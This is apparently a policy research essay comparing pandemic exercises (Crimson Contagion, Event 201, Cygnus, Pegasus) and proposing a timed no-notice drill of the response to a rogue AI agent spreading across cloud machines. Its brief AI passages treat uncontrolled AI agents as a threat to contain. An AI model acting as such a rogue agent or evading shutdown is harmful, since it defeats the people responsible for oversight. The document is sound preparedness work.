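Public health agencies already time some of their drills, and an AI company could do the same with its own engineers. To measure the whole response, the exercise would also need to include a cloud provider and the government agency that would have to act, because much of the delay may occur when one organization hands the problem to another.

It might begin at 2:40 on a Sunday morning, when controllers release a harmless test agent on a few machines they have set aside at the cloud provider. The staff on duty don't know that an exercise is planned. The clock starts at the first activity that their monitoring could detect. The controllers then record the times when

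- a duty engineer opens an incident;
- analysts state in writing what the agent is and who owns it;
- enough officials to make a decision have joined a call;
- those officials issue a written decision;
- someone with the legal power to do so signs an order;
- the cloud provider confirms that it has cut off the test machines.

The staff must use their own contact lists. If the agency's contact at the cloud provider has left the company, the time spent finding the right person is part of the result.

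A surprise exercise needs safeguards, especially when participants could mistake it for a foreign attack. A few senior people in each organisation should know about it in advance. The controllers should be able to stop it at once, and they must prevent any order from reaching machines outside the test.

Speed alone would be a poor target because people can hurry through a step and get it wrong, and an agency could halve its response time just by assuming that every alarm is real. Some runs should therefore involve a false alarm, or an attack that a person has disguised as the work of a rogue AI. The organisers would count wrong attributions and unnecessary shutdowns as well as measuring response time.

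The organisers would need several runs before and after each repair, with different agents and shifts, because response times vary. If three runs before a repair took, hypothetically, 9, 14 and 31 hours, a single 12-hour run afterwards could easily be luck. Comparing the results with those of a similar agency that hadn't yet made the repair would help rule out other causes, such as better monitoring software that both had installed.

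Some steps would still be hard to measure. A legislature won't vote real money for a fictional emergency, and no one will shut down a working power plant to see how long it takes. Organisers would have to estimate those durations from past emergencies and add them to the measured times. They should report the two separately so that readers don't mistake the estimates for measurements.

No AI exercise appears to have published measured response times. Smith and colleagues give none for Robot Insurgency, even for the discussion. CISA's exercises were also tabletops. AI companies may have timed their own staff in private drills. Those timings would be valuable, but a drill inside one company can't show how long it takes to reach the right official in Washington or to get a lawful order back.

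## Crimson Contagion and Event 201: how they were run and what they found

Crimson Contagion, which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) held in 2019, came much closer to measuring response time than any published AI exercise. In its final stage, officials worked from their own operations centres, using their own forms and conference calls, and four days of play represented roughly four days of the outbreak. Event 201, held in New York two months later, was a three-and-a-half-hour tabletop exercise. Comparing the two helps show which problems appear only when people use real procedures.

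### Four stages

The 2009 influenza pandemic and the Ebola and Zika outbreaks had persuaded HHS that the country needed to prepare for emergencies in which FEMA isn't in charge. FEMA normally coordinates the federal response to a disaster, but federal plans from 2017 and 2018 make HHS the lead agency in an influenza pandemic. The draft after-action report of October 2019, HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Key Findings*, describes four stages:

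- On 23 and 24 January, HHS staff went through their own plans in a tabletop exercise.
- On 10 April, officials from Chicago, Illinois and the federal agencies in the region held a second tabletop.
- On 14 and 15 May, federal agencies, the National Security Council and the participating states attended a seminar on how the government would organise its response.
- From 13 to 16 August, they took part in the functional exercise.

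The City of Chicago (2019), which hosted part of the series, gives the same dates. The exercises ran in roughly the order FEMA advises, starting with discussion and working up to operations.

The participants in August included 12 states, 19 federal departments and agencies, 15 tribal nations and pueblos, 74 regional coalitions or local health departments, 87 hospitals, and more than 100 private organisations. At least 35 operations centres opened for the exercise. Controllers in Washington played the states and agencies that weren't taking part, and evaluators at each site compared the players' actions with those set out in the plans.

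In the scenario, tourists fall ill in China with a new strain of H7N9, a bird flu virus, and carry it home on flights around the world. The first American case appears in Chicago. Forecasters expect 110 million Americans to fall ill, 7.7 million to need hospital care and 586,000 to die. The government has a stockpile of H7N9 vaccine made for the 2013 and 2017 strains. A dose could prime people's immune systems, but they would still need a vaccine that matches the new strain, which manufacturers are still developing.

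### Play began on day 47

The functional exercise began 47 days after the first American case was identified. By then the health secretary had declared a public health emergency, and the World Health Organization had declared a pandemic. The government had decided to offer the stockpiled vaccine to people at high risk and to critical workers. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had advised schools in affected areas to open two weeks late.

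The exercise therefore didn't test the early decisions. Participants didn't have to notice an unusual cluster of patients, identify the virus or declare an emergency on little evidence, because all of this had already happened in the script when play began. Counted the same way, from the first confirmed American case, day 47 of COVID-19 fell in early March 2020, so officials who took part in August 2019 had practised nothing they would need in the first six weeks of the outbreak.

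The late start suited HHS's aim of studying how dozens of agencies coordinate under strain, but it meant that the players were working together for the first time on an outbreak that was nearly seven weeks old. HHS acknowledges this in a footnote about the confusion over conference calls, which agencies would probably have sorted out by day 47 of a real response. It argues that the same confusion would be likely at the start of a response under an unfamiliar lead agency. If so, the findings on coordination apply more to the first week of a response than to the seventh.

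### The strategic gaps

The final version, HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), begins with a message from Robert Kadlec, the assistant secretary who directed the exercise. Dated 9 December 2019, it lists "three strategic gaps", a summary that the October draft lacks. Kadlec actually numbers four, apparently because he treats two problems with capabilities as one gap:

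1. Authorities: a presidential directive of 2016 allows a department such as HHS to lead the response to an unusual threat, but gives it no means of coordinating other departments or assigning them tasks.
2. Funding: HHS doesn't have enough money for a pandemic of this size and probably couldn't draw on FEMA's disaster fund, so it would have to ask Congress.
3. Capabilities, procurement: vaccine development and the purchase of other medical supplies need large sums quickly. If the money is late, vaccines are late and other countries buy up the scarce supplies first.
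4. Capabilities, production: the United States lacks the factories or raw materials for almost all the medical supplies it would need, and world production would also fall short.

Kadlec writes that the exercise "confirmed" these gaps, which is the right word because they were already known. A Think Global Health commentary published during the COVID-19 crisis traces warnings about American pandemic preparedness back to the 1990s and argues that the exercise exposed a twenty-year failure. Officials could have learned that most masks come from abroad without an exercise involving 87 hospitals. The functional exercise contributed more through its detailed record of how requests, money and instructions got stuck.

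### Waiting for money

On the third day, the National Security Council called a short-notice virtual meeting of its Domestic Resilience Group, which discusses policy for domestic emergencies. Twenty-four of the 29 invited departments and agencies joined. Participants put the cost of manufacturing vaccines at 6.2 billion dollars. The draft adds 2 billion for antiviral drugs and 1 billion for supplies such as syringes and protective equipment, bringing the total to 9.2 billion. The final version recommends providing more than 10 billion as soon as anyone identifies the new virus.

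HHS had far less than that available. Congress had rarely put money into the Public Health Emergency Fund, and never enough for a severe pandemic. HHS would have had to request extra funds, which it says can often take more than two months to arrive. If it had asked on day 47, it could have started spending after day 100.

This is the longest delay that HHS puts a number on, but the figure comes from experience with earlier emergencies and was not measured in the exercise. The exercise did show that the people who would need the money knew of no reliable faster way to get it.

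They discussed the Stafford Act, the law that opens FEMA's Disaster Relief Fund. Under it, a president can declare an "emergency", a term broad enough to cover a pandemic, but normally only when a governor asks. Declaring a "major disaster" brings more help, but the act's definition of that term doesn't mention pandemics. A declaration would also be unlikely to pay for vaccine purchases. There was little precedent for using the act in a natural outbreak. The draft says that no president had done so, while the final version notes two emergency declarations over West Nile virus in 2000.

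States had trouble using even the money they already held. Illinois and Chicago asked to redirect federal preparedness grants to the response. HHS and CDC agreed orally to lift the restrictions for 30 days but sent nothing in writing, and without written approval the states couldn't have used the money for anything new. Colorado asked CDC how it could use its grant and never got an answer. In a tabletop exercise, the players would probably have treated the oral agreement as a decision and moved on.

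A lack of money can also delay steps that seem unrelated to finance, such as closing schools. During the exercise, CDC recommended that schools open six weeks late. Chicago's health department estimated that closures would cost the city about $40 million a week, and state officials worried about children who get their only hot meals at school. States were less likely to follow the advice until they knew emergency funding had been approved. A government that arranged the money earlier might therefore get schools closed sooner.

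### Two agencies in charge

In an earlier 90-minute tabletop for senior officials, deputies from the departments agreed that HHS would be the lead agency in a pandemic, with support from FEMA. Participants in the May seminar confirmed this, and HHS thought the question was settled. But in the weeks before the functional exercise, officials turned out to mean different things by it. Some thought HHS would lead the whole response, while others thought it would lead only on health and FEMA would manage the wider consequences.

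The players followed the second interpretation, and agencies and states didn't know whom to report to. FEMA asked HHS for guidance on matters outside medicine, and HHS often failed to answer before the exercise ended. At the third day's meeting, some agencies were still unsure whether FEMA or HHS was in charge and which would assign their tasks. Presidential directives from 2003 and 2016 gave conflicting guidance.

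The White House briefing followed the same pattern. Officials had agreed in the senior tabletop, and again at the seminar, that HHS would prepare a single briefing for the National Security Council on behalf of the whole government. HHS sent one on the first day, but on the second day FEMA sent its own, using its usual template and mailing list, and some of the information differed from HHS's. Senior officials no longer knew which briefing to rely on.

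This may be the most useful result in the series for anyone designing AI exercises. Two discussion-based events had produced an agreement that everybody accepted, but it broke down on the second day of work with real procedures, even though nobody had changed their mind. FEMA's staff probably just did what they do in every disaster. When RAND's players agree that the government should isolate a data centre, or CISA's agree to share information, they may differ just as much in what they understand that to mean.

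The two agencies also used computer systems that couldn't exchange data. When a request reached the health desk at FEMA's coordination centre, staff typed it into HHS's system by hand, waited for a reply and typed that back into FEMA's. This retyping delayed each request, however quickly the experts answered. As a partial remedy, the players suggested giving more HHS staff access to FEMA's system and teaching them to use it.

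### How states asked for supplies

States that needed ventilators, antiviral drugs or protective equipment had no standard request form, so they wrote essay-style requests that federal staff had to interpret. Many requests received no acknowledgement, so states sent them again, and the duplicates slowed the process down further. Some officials didn't know whether to write to HHS's preparedness office, to CDC or to both. Three offices controlled different kinds of supplies and tracked them in separate systems.

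During the August 2019 exercise, one state expected a sharp rise in cases and asked for its full share of ventilators and vaccine from the federal stockpiles. HHS refused after assessing conditions there itself. The state had no plan for a refusal because it had believed that the supplies were already set aside for it and that it could decide when it needed them. The exercise revealed this misunderstanding before a real emergency, but someone still had to settle the rule for releasing supplies.

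These failures give a rough indication of response speed. On the first day, HHS's New England office asked, on behalf of its states, how to put crisis standards of care into practice, meaning the rules for treating patients when there isn't enough equipment for all of them. The question went to a group of senior HHS leaders, and no answer had come by the end of the fourth day. A reply would therefore have taken at least three days, but we can't tell how much longer. HHS mentions several other requests that went unanswered, some even after reminders and an intervention by the exercise staff.

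The reports don't include figures for how long a typical request took to get an answer. HHS staff had logs from every site, so they could have published this time and measured it again after introducing a standard form. Without those figures, a later exercise could show that the form existed but not how much time it saved.

The exercise itself also caused some of the delays. CDC didn't use all the systems it normally would to collect and send out information. The states' confusion over antiviral drugs arose partly because nobody had updated a database of supplies for the scenario. But players don't always report problems when they occur. Only three of the twelve states said during the exercise that they were unclear about how the government would distribute vaccine and other stockpiled supplies, but nearly all twelve confirmed it at a meeting afterwards.

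### Foreign factories and conflicting advice

Dependence on foreign production limits how much better administration can help. The United States couldn't make enough protective equipment, needles or syringes, and lacked some of the raw materials for vaccines. HHS expected other countries to keep their supplies for their own people. Even if Congress had released the money on the first day, American buyers would have been competing for too few goods. New factories take too long to build during an emergency, so they have to be built beforehand.

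Players considered using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government require companies to give its orders priority. They couldn't work out whether or how it applied to a pandemic. A lawyer could have answered that question at any time, but the exercise showed that the people who might have to use the power didn't understand it.

Official advice also caused confusion. One HHS office sent hospitals and other private organisations a document containing incorrect information, and federal players didn't know whether anyone should have checked it first. States didn't understand why HHS had told them to stop giving the seasonal flu vaccine, which many pharmacies would already have received. School districts made their own decisions about closing, so neighbouring schools did different things. In each case, people would lose time working out which instruction to follow, and some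 would follow the wrong one.

Even joining a conference call could be difficult. Many calls had vague titles or acronyms for names. Many state press officers didn't get the number for the call meant for them because neither HHS's preparedness office nor CDC had their contact details. RAND's players thought they would need a list of contacts at every company that makes or runs vulnerable machines, but HHS lacked a complete list even for state health departments, which it had worked with for decades.

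Some parts of the exercise went well. Virtual meetings of senior officials worked without serious technical problems. Agency representatives who sat in each other's operations centres answered questions quickly. Planners from several agencies listed the decisions leaders would face and the information they would need for each. HHS also added recommendations, which the October draft lacks. Most name a responsible body, such as HHS, CDC or Congress, but they set no deadlines, and many ask the body only to "consider" a step.

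### Event 201

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security held Event 201 on 18 October 2019 with the World Economic Forum and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. The organisers wanted to show where governments and companies would have to work together in a severe pandemic, and they streamed the discussion live.

In their scenario, a new coronavirus passes from bats to pigs and then to people. The outbreak starts on pig farms in Brazil, spreads through crowded South American cities and reaches other continents by air. The designers modelled the virus largely on SARS, the coronavirus disease that broke out in 2003, but made it easier to catch from people with mild symptoms. No vaccine is available in the first year. The scenario ends after 18 months, with 65 million people dead. In January 2020, after the COVID-19 outbreak had begun, the organisers said that the exercise had not been a prediction.

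Fifteen players formed a fictional international board that advised on the pandemic. They included the head of China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention, a senior official from the American CDC, a former deputy director of the CIA, and executives from companies such as Lufthansa, Johnson & Johnson and Marriott. Between news reports and briefings, they discussed the supply of medical goods, trade and travel, finance, and public communication, including false information.

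Afterwards the three organisers issued seven recommendations. The right-hand column below is an interpretation of who was in a position to carry them out.

| Recommendation | Who could act |
|---|---|
| Plan how to use companies' essential capabilities in a pandemic | Any government or large company could begin alone |
| Enlarge international stockpiles of medical supplies | Governments and international bodies, with manufacturers |
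| Keep travel and trade going | Mainly governments, which control borders; carriers can prepare |
| Support the development and rapid manufacture of vaccines, treatments and tests | Governments, with money from legislatures |
| Recognise the economic burden of pandemics and press for better preparation | Individual companies and business associations |
| Give priority to reducing the economic damage | International lenders and the governments that fund them |
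| Develop ways to counter false information before the next pandemic | Governments, news organisations and social media companies |

Most of these recommendations are sensible, but they address whole classes of institution, so a finance minister could agree with all of them and still conclude that somebody else should go first. The players included people with real influence in their own organisations, and an airline executive could go home and revise the company's pandemic plan. But the board they formed was fictional, so they had no powers as a group.

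Event 201's emphasis on cooperation between governments and companies is weak evidence that such cooperation was the main thing missing, since the organisers had chosen it as their theme. The scenario is more impressive because it raised difficulties that a flu exercise with a partly useful stockpiled vaccine could easily miss. It involved a coronavirus spread by people who were only mildly ill, with no vaccine for a year.

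### How they compare with the AI games

| | Crimson Contagion, August | Event 201 | RAND's Robot Insurgency | Intelligence Rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | Staff of the agencies that would respond | Senior figures on an imaginary board | Analysts and some current or former officials | Mostly informed outsiders |
| Procedures | Mostly real | Imagined | Imagined | Rules and a facilitator's rulings |
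| Threat | New strain of a familiar virus | New virus of a known family | Uncontrolled AI agents, without precedent | Radically transformative AI, without precedent |
| Start of play | Day 47 of the American outbreak | After the virus has begun to spread | After an attack has killed 26 people | Years before the final danger |
| Written result | Detailed findings; most recommendations name a body | Seven general recommendations | Missing capabilities and questions for planners | Patterns that the facilitators recall from many games |

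Event 201 was more like RAND's exercises than like Crimson Contagion. In Event 201 and RAND's exercises, well-informed people heard a briefing, discussed what ought to happen and left the practical steps to others. What an exercise can reveal therefore depends more on its format than on its subject. Participants in a tabletop on AI or disease will say that governments should cooperate with companies, but they won't discover practical failures such as press officers not getting the phone number.

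Players' authority matters because officials who would do the job know how their agencies work and may still be there when a real emergency comes. Government Technology reports that Connecticut's health department had dozens of people in Crimson Contagion, and that many of them were leading the state's response to COVID-19 within months. Few of RAND's 50 players were likely to handle an AI emergency. But including real officials couldn't make up for powers that nobody had. HHS sent its own staff into Crimson Contagion, and they still couldn't give orders to another department.

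Planners of AI exercises can't simply copy Crimson Contagion, because a functional exercise needs procedures to test. HHS had two federal plans that assigned roles in a pandemic, though they did so poorly. No comparable public plan exists for an AI agent spreading through networks, and CISA's playbook covers only voluntary information sharing. Someone would have to write at least a rough plan before a functional exercise could be run.

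Much of the response wouldn't need a special plan, however. An AI emergency would also probably fall to a lead agency other than FEMA, perhaps one with no power to assign tasks to other agencies. Officials would still have to brief the White House, answer requests from states and find money that Congress hadn't yet approved. They could test all of this now with an AI scenario and existing procedures. Based on Crimson Contagion, they would probably find problems within two days.

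The pandemic exercises dealt with a much more familiar threat than the AI exercises did. There had been four influenza pandemics since 1918, so HHS could base its forecasts on records and ask whether hospitals had enough ventilators. RAND's designers had to invent how AI agents would behave. The virus also could not plan, and nobody in Crimson Contagion had to decide whether a foreign state was behind the outbreak, whereas attribution delayed every session of Robot Insurgency. An AI response could therefore face all the administrative delays that HHS found, after an initial delay to establish who or what was responsible.

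Planning around a familiar threat is risky because agencies may prepare for the version they know. Antiviral drugs for influenza and a stockpile of H7N9 vaccine would be of little use against a coronavirus. The findings about money, leadership and request forms are safer to act on because they don't depend on the virus. The AI findings could be sorted in the same way, by how much they depend on the particular threat. A list of contacts at cloud companies would be useful in almost any AI emergency, but a weapon against one kind of rogue agent might not work against the one that appears.

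Event 201's organisers published their recommendations, while HHS restricted its Crimson Contagion report and released it only in September 2020, after a freedom of information request. An agency may write more frankly about its failures when it doesn't expect the public to read the report. But outsiders then can't press it to fix those failures, and the other organisations that most need the findings, such as hospitals that didn't take part, may never see them.

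## What became of the pandemic exercises' findings

Crimson Contagion's functional exercise ended on 16 August 2019. On 30 December, 136 days later, the CDC learned from a public report that a new virus was spreading in China, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. In the meantime HHS had written up the exercise's findings, but neither HHS nor FEMA had acted on them. Officials from both agencies told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, that they had not managed to do so before they had to respond to COVID-19 (*Biodefense*, 2021).

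Crimson Contagion alone is a weak test of whether exercises lead to fixes, because four and a half months is too little time to fix a large problem. Exercises held years earlier are a fairer test. The United States had held dozens, and the British government had held a large one, Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016.

### How a finding is supposed to become a repair

The states' requests for supplies in Crimson Contagion make a simple example. If everything works, the finding passes through six stages:

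1. Evaluators notice that federal staff struggle to interpret the states' requests.
2. The after-action report records the problem and its cause, the lack of a standard form.
3. The agencies agree on a corrective action, which is to write one form and send it to every state.
4. Someone with authority over all the offices that handle requests becomes the owner, with a deadline and whatever staff or money the job needs.
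5. The owner finishes the form and the offices start using it.
6. In a later exercise, evaluators check whether states use the form and get answers sooner.

*Module 1*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (Hallett, 2024), proposes a timetable for acting on an exercise's findings. A government should publish a report within three months of the exercise and, within six months, an action plan that names the body responsible for each step. It should also hold a nationwide pandemic exercise at least every three years. Officials would then have up to 30 months to carry out the plan before the next exercise tested the result.

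Repairs often stall when an agency has to find an owner, someone responsible for getting them done. In Crimson Contagion, three offices controlled different kinds of supplies. An official can write a form in an afternoon, but any of those offices could ignore it unless the owner could overrule them. Larger repairs need money that only a legislature or finance ministry can provide. If the owner changes jobs halfway through, there may be nobody left who remembers why the repair mattered. Restricting the report removes outside pressure to finish the repair. Without a retest, the agency can count a repair as finished because a document exists.

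GAO identified 74 American exercises on biological incidents between 2009 and 2019 that involved at least two federal departments or agencies, but could get detailed information on only 42. Agencies said they had never written an after-action report, could not find one, or could not determine who had the authority to release it.

### What HHS could have repaired by January 2020

Some problems found in Crimson Contagion would have taken much longer to fix than others. The table below separates fixes that a few officials could probably have finished by January 2020 from those that needed Congress, the president or years of building. This division is an interpretation, since HHS didn't sort its recommendations this way.

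| Problem in August 2019 | Feasible by January 2020 | Would take longer |
|---|---|---|
| States had no standard way to request supplies | One form and one address to send it to | Connecting HHS's and FEMA's computer systems |
| HHS and FEMA sent the White House competing briefings | A written agreement on who sends the briefing | Power for HHS to assign tasks to other departments |
| Players didn't know how the Stafford Act and the Defense Production Act applied to a pandemic | A legal opinion on each | Amending the laws |
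| HHS had too little emergency money | A draft request to Congress | A standing fund that Congress keeps filled |
| Most protective equipment came from abroad | A list of American manufacturers and what each could produce | New factories |

The quick repairs would have been worth making, and HHS could have begun them without a final report, because the October draft already described most of the problems. Being busy with COVID-19 explains why officials did nothing from January onwards, but not why they did nothing in the autumn. But HHS was not unusually slow. Under Hallett's timetable, an action plan would have been due in mid-February 2020, almost four weeks after doctors confirmed the first American case, so even an agency that met every deadline could have entered the pandemic without a finished plan.

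The larger problems were much older than the exercise. GAO examined 19 after-action reports from 2009 to 2019, eleven on exercises and eight on real outbreaks, and found 155 problems that involved more than one federal agency. Coordinating operations and resources accounted for 54 of them, and information for 52. After an anthrax exercise in 2010, for example, the Department of Homeland Security noted that states and cities needed a clearer idea of what information each federal agency would request from them. In 2015 the Defense Department found that the government as a whole lacked spare capacity to respond to a biological attack. In 2019 HHS found that the Public Health Emergency Fund was too small. Congress had added no money to it since 1999.

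These counts need care because "coordination" is so broad that evaluators would probably find a problem with it after almost any exercise, however much the agencies had improved. GAO also chose its 19 reports by judgement rather than at random, and did not check whether agencies had completed individual repairs. The empty fund is stronger evidence because it is a single, specific gap that stayed open for two decades.

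### The first sixty days

The committee's Democratic majority published a review of the Republican administration's early response in December 2022, after almost two years of work. Some of its judgements are contested, but the dates of the main decisions are easy to check. The table sets them beside the problems players had encountered in August 2019.

| Date in 2020 | Days after first confirmed US case | Decision | In Crimson Contagion |
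|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 10 | The health secretary declares a public health emergency, and the government restricts travel from China | The script had settled the declaration before play began |
| 24 February | 34 | The White House asks Congress for emergency money | HHS lacked funds and expected to wait more than two months for them |
| 26 February | 36 | The vice president replaces the health secretary as head of the White House task force | Agencies disagreed about who was in charge |
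| 13 March | 52 | The president declares a nationwide emergency under the Stafford Act | Players were unsure how far the act covered a pandemic |
| 16 March | 55 | The administration makes its first large nationwide attempt to slow the spread | States and school districts followed different advice |
| 18 March | 57 | The president orders FEMA to take over the response from HHS | Players disagreed about what HHS's leading role covered |
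| 21 March | 60 | The government signs its first large contracts for protective equipment | HHS expected other countries to buy up supplies first |

The delay over money began before Congress was involved. Alex Azar, the health secretary, told the committee that he had warned the White House budget office in early February that the government would need a large sum for vaccines, tests and protective equipment. The budget office sent the request to Congress about three weeks later. The request said that lack of money had not held any agency back, but many officials told the committee that it had. With a standing fund, HHS could have started buying in those weeks without waiting for either the budget office or Congress.

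Buying earlier would have mattered because delivery was slow. Manufacturers delivered nothing under the 21 March contracts until May, at least 41 days later, and May's deliveries were less than 2% of the 598 million respirators on order. If HHS had signed the same contracts on 31 January and manufacturers had needed equally long, the first deliveries would have arrived around mid-March. This estimate is rough because manufacturers might have filled orders faster in February, before demand peaked, or they might have lacked the same materials. One American manufacturer did offer several times between January and March to increase production, but the government declined.

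The states' requests also went much as they had in the exercise. Federal records from March show that at least a week passed between several states' requests for protective equipment and its distribution. Without a comparable figure from Crimson Contagion, it is unclear whether states waited longer than in August. Officials had not settled the rule for releasing supplies, which had surprised one state during the exercise. They divided the federal stockpile by population rather than need, so New Jersey received less than 5% of the respirators it asked for, while North Dakota got more than 73,000 without asking for any. They did not decide to allocate by need until 19 April, the day they distributed the last of the protective equipment held for the states.

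The plan that agencies adapted for COVID-19 in mid-March confirmed HHS as the lead agency, but within days the president gave the job to FEMA, which had never led the response to an infectious disease. One FEMA official recalled "reorganizing the government in two hours". Officials told the committee that the change caused confusion at first, but that the response eventually improved. If HHS had spent the autumn of 2019 perfecting the arrangements under its own leadership, some of that work would have been out of date by late March.

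The 55 days before the first nationwide measures are harder to connect to the exercise's findings. In late January, Chinese scientists told the deputy national security adviser that the virus was spreading uncontrolled and that about half of those infected had no symptoms. This information reached the president. On 9 February, a health official at the Department of Veterans Affairs warned senior colleagues that the country was only a couple of weeks behind China. The administration still concentrated on keeping the virus out. It also lacked good evidence of how far the virus had spread, because the CDC's test kits were faulty and the agency had tested fewer than 1,200 people by the end of February. A request form or a legal opinion would not have helped with either problem.

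### What nobody had practised

Crimson Contagion began on day 47 of its outbreak, so its players never had to bring Americans home from the country where the disease started. In 2020 that was one of HHS's first tasks. GAO found that HHS was unprepared because it had never exercised the return of citizens during a pandemic. When the first flight from Wuhan reached the quarantine facility, the different parts of HHS were confused about which agency was in charge. The exercise's outbreak also started in China, so its designers could have included the flights if they had begun play earlier.

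Medical supplies were a larger omission. GAO knew which skills and functions 28 of the exercises were meant to test, and none of them listed supply chain security. Only four exercises and one series listed logistics. Intentional attacks were the most common scenario, used in 24 of the 71 exercises for which GAO knew the threat. Another 22 covered influenza, and 13 covered other natural diseases in humans. An official in one state suggested an exercise with severe shortages and no vaccine. Event 201 had used roughly that scenario, but it didn't include the state and federal staff who would have to find the supplies.

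Getting people to take part was also hard. Officials from one state told GAO that some localities had considered such exercises a waste of time because they thought the scenario would never happen. This is a problem for anyone planning AI exercises, since a scenario that looks far-fetched to a busy official may be the one most worth practising.

GAO concluded that the federal government had no mechanism to make agencies carry out fixes that involved several of them. Department heads were each responsible for their own agency, and officials from public health associations said that lessons did not pass from one administration to the next. GAO therefore made 16 recommendations, four to each of four departments. These included using a joint team to look for recurring problems, find their causes and name the agencies responsible for fixing them. The departments broadly agreed.

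GAO has since closed all 16 recommendations as "no longer valid". A new biodefense strategy in 2022 put the White House in charge and abolished the joint team and the committee above it without transferring their duties to another body. The change could turn out well, since the White House may be better placed to give orders to several departments, but GAO's proposal for tracking lessons was dropped in the reorganisation. Chris Currie, the GAO director responsible for the review, told Federal News Network that nobody had carried out a really comprehensive after-action review of COVID-19.

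### Exercise Cygnus and its 22 lessons

British officials had far more time than HHS to act on their exercise's findings. In October 2016, more than 950 people from government departments, the health services, prisons and local emergency groups took part in the three-day Exercise Cygnus. They worked through four simulated meetings of COBR, the British government's crisis centre. The scenario was set in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The players therefore skipped the first weeks, as their American counterparts did three years later.

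The organisers concluded that Britain's plans, policies and capabilities were inadequate for a severe pandemic, and they drew 22 detailed lessons. For example, the health service and social care could not expand enough, and officials relied on their memories of the 2009 swine flu instead of consulting the plans.

At first the government followed up on Exercise Cygnus fairly well. In February 2017 a ministerial committee discussed pandemic influenza, and in March officials set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, with a work plan and a deadline of early 2018. But Hallett found that the ministers had not referred to the exercise's main conclusion, and that the board's plan left out the more radical measures against transmission that ministers had agreed officials should consider.

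After that the work slowed. By August 2017 a senior official was warning that the health department had not committed enough resources to it. The ministerial committee never met again. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him. But the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, when the government moved civil servants to Operation Yellowhammer, its planning for leaving the European Union without a deal. The board next met on 23 January 2020.

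In June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete, so the government had finished at most eight when COVID-19 arrived. It had a draft pandemic bill and had done some work on managing deaths, but had not finished planning how hospitals and care homes would expand. Scotland had completed 14 lessons. Another influenza exercise would have exposed the lack of progress, but the National Audit Office, which audits British public spending, found that officials had paused or postponed work on scheduling one for 2019–20, according to ITV News' *Pandemic plans 'not adequate' and 'not fully implemented' when Covid hit* (2021).

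Acting fully on all 22 lessons would still have left a large gap in Britain's preparations, because the players' task in Cygnus did not include stopping the virus from spreading. A smaller exercise in February 2016, Exercise Alice, came closer to what Britain needed in 2020. Its players dealt with an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus, and discussed quarantine, border checks and how South Korea had contained the disease. They agreed on 12 actions, including a plan for expanding testing and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation at home, but nobody was made responsible for any of them. The department's top civil servant told the Inquiry that it had only partly pursued some of the actions, and it never produced the paper on South Korea or the plans for quarantine.

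Organisations that might have asked about Alice did not know about it. The Local Government Association, which represents local councils, learned of the exercise through the Inquiry in autumn 2022. Its chief executive said that knowing about the possible importance of quarantine would have changed councils' planning. Only 8 of the 42 local emergency groups had taken part in Cygnus, and the association obtained the Cygnus report only after another body took legal action in 2020.

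Hallett blames the inaction on scarce resources, bureaucracy, poor institutional memory and possibly a lack of openness. She concludes that governments had concentrated on holding exercises and writing reports, which had become "an end in themselves", and that Britain would have been far better prepared if it had acted on the lessons. Her evidence is unusually good, since the Inquiry could compel people to hand over documents and heard 68 witnesses. But her conclusion about preparedness is a judgement made with hindsight, and she doesn't estimate how many days acting on the lessons would have saved.

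Moving staff to Yellowhammer, the planning for a no-deal exit from the European Union, explains part of the delay. The move can be defended, because the exit had a set date and no one knew when a pandemic would come. But the board had already missed its deadline by the time no-deal planning reached its height. A Cabinet Office official also counted at least 32 emergencies since 2009 that had forced his department to put other work aside, so repairs that have to wait for a quiet year may never be made.

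### Knowledge that no report records

Defenders of exercises can argue that lists of completed actions miss much of their value, since after-action reports don't record the contacts people make or what they learn about other agencies. Department of Homeland Security officials told GAO that such benefits had steadily improved preparedness since 2009, with each exercise taking up problems that an earlier one had found. They pointed to new plans and to HHS and FEMA staff working side by side during COVID-19. Defenders could also cite Connecticut's participants in Crimson Contagion as an example.

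Oliver Dowden, a former Cabinet Office minister, told the Inquiry that Yellowhammer had left Britain "match fit" for COVID-19, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could move to the pandemic response. Other witnesses said officials had also learned more about supply chains and built up stocks of medicines. Yellowhammer was a plan for a real event, not an exercise, but it suggests that practice and spare staff from one emergency can help in another, even if nobody planned it that way.

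The defence is plausible, and the evidence can't rule it out, because nobody timed officials with and without such experience. But the experience only helps if the people who have it take part in the response. Robert Kadlec, who had directed Crimson Contagion, learned from a news report on 2 March 2020 that he would lead HHS's response, and the White House task force later excluded him from its meetings. The switch to FEMA also changed whom the states had to deal with. Officials from two states told GAO that the response did not go as they had practised, especially when they asked for supplies from the federal stockpile. They may have lost time because they had learned a procedure that no longer applied.

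GAO interviewed officials from ten states, eight of them chosen partly to include both participants and non-participants in Crimson Contagion. Officials from five of the ten said they had felt underprepared. Ten states are too few to show whether taking part made a difference. Even if participants did better, the contacts they made could not have filled an empty emergency fund or produced masks that American factories didn't make. Without anyone fixing the problems they found, exercises could at most have sped up the steps that depend on people knowing each other.

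### Pegasus, six years later

Britain's next large test was Exercise Pegasus, with live play on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025. Thousands of people across the United Kingdom took part. They responded to a new enterovirus from a fictional island, and the three days covered its emergence, the attempt to contain it and the effort to limit the damage, according to the ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). Players faced the early decisions themselves, which corrected an important weakness of Cygnus.

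The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium* reports that seventeen local emergency groups took part in Exercise Solaris, a tabletop meant to prepare for Pegasus, and that feedback from them cited inconsistent guidance and a lack of resources as obstacles to a response. American states had already complained of conflicting advice in Crimson Contagion. *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus*, a board paper by Marsh, shows that NHS England and the health department were still developing a pandemic response plan shortly before the exercise. Testing unfinished arrangements is a sensible way to improve them, but the finished plan will need testing too.

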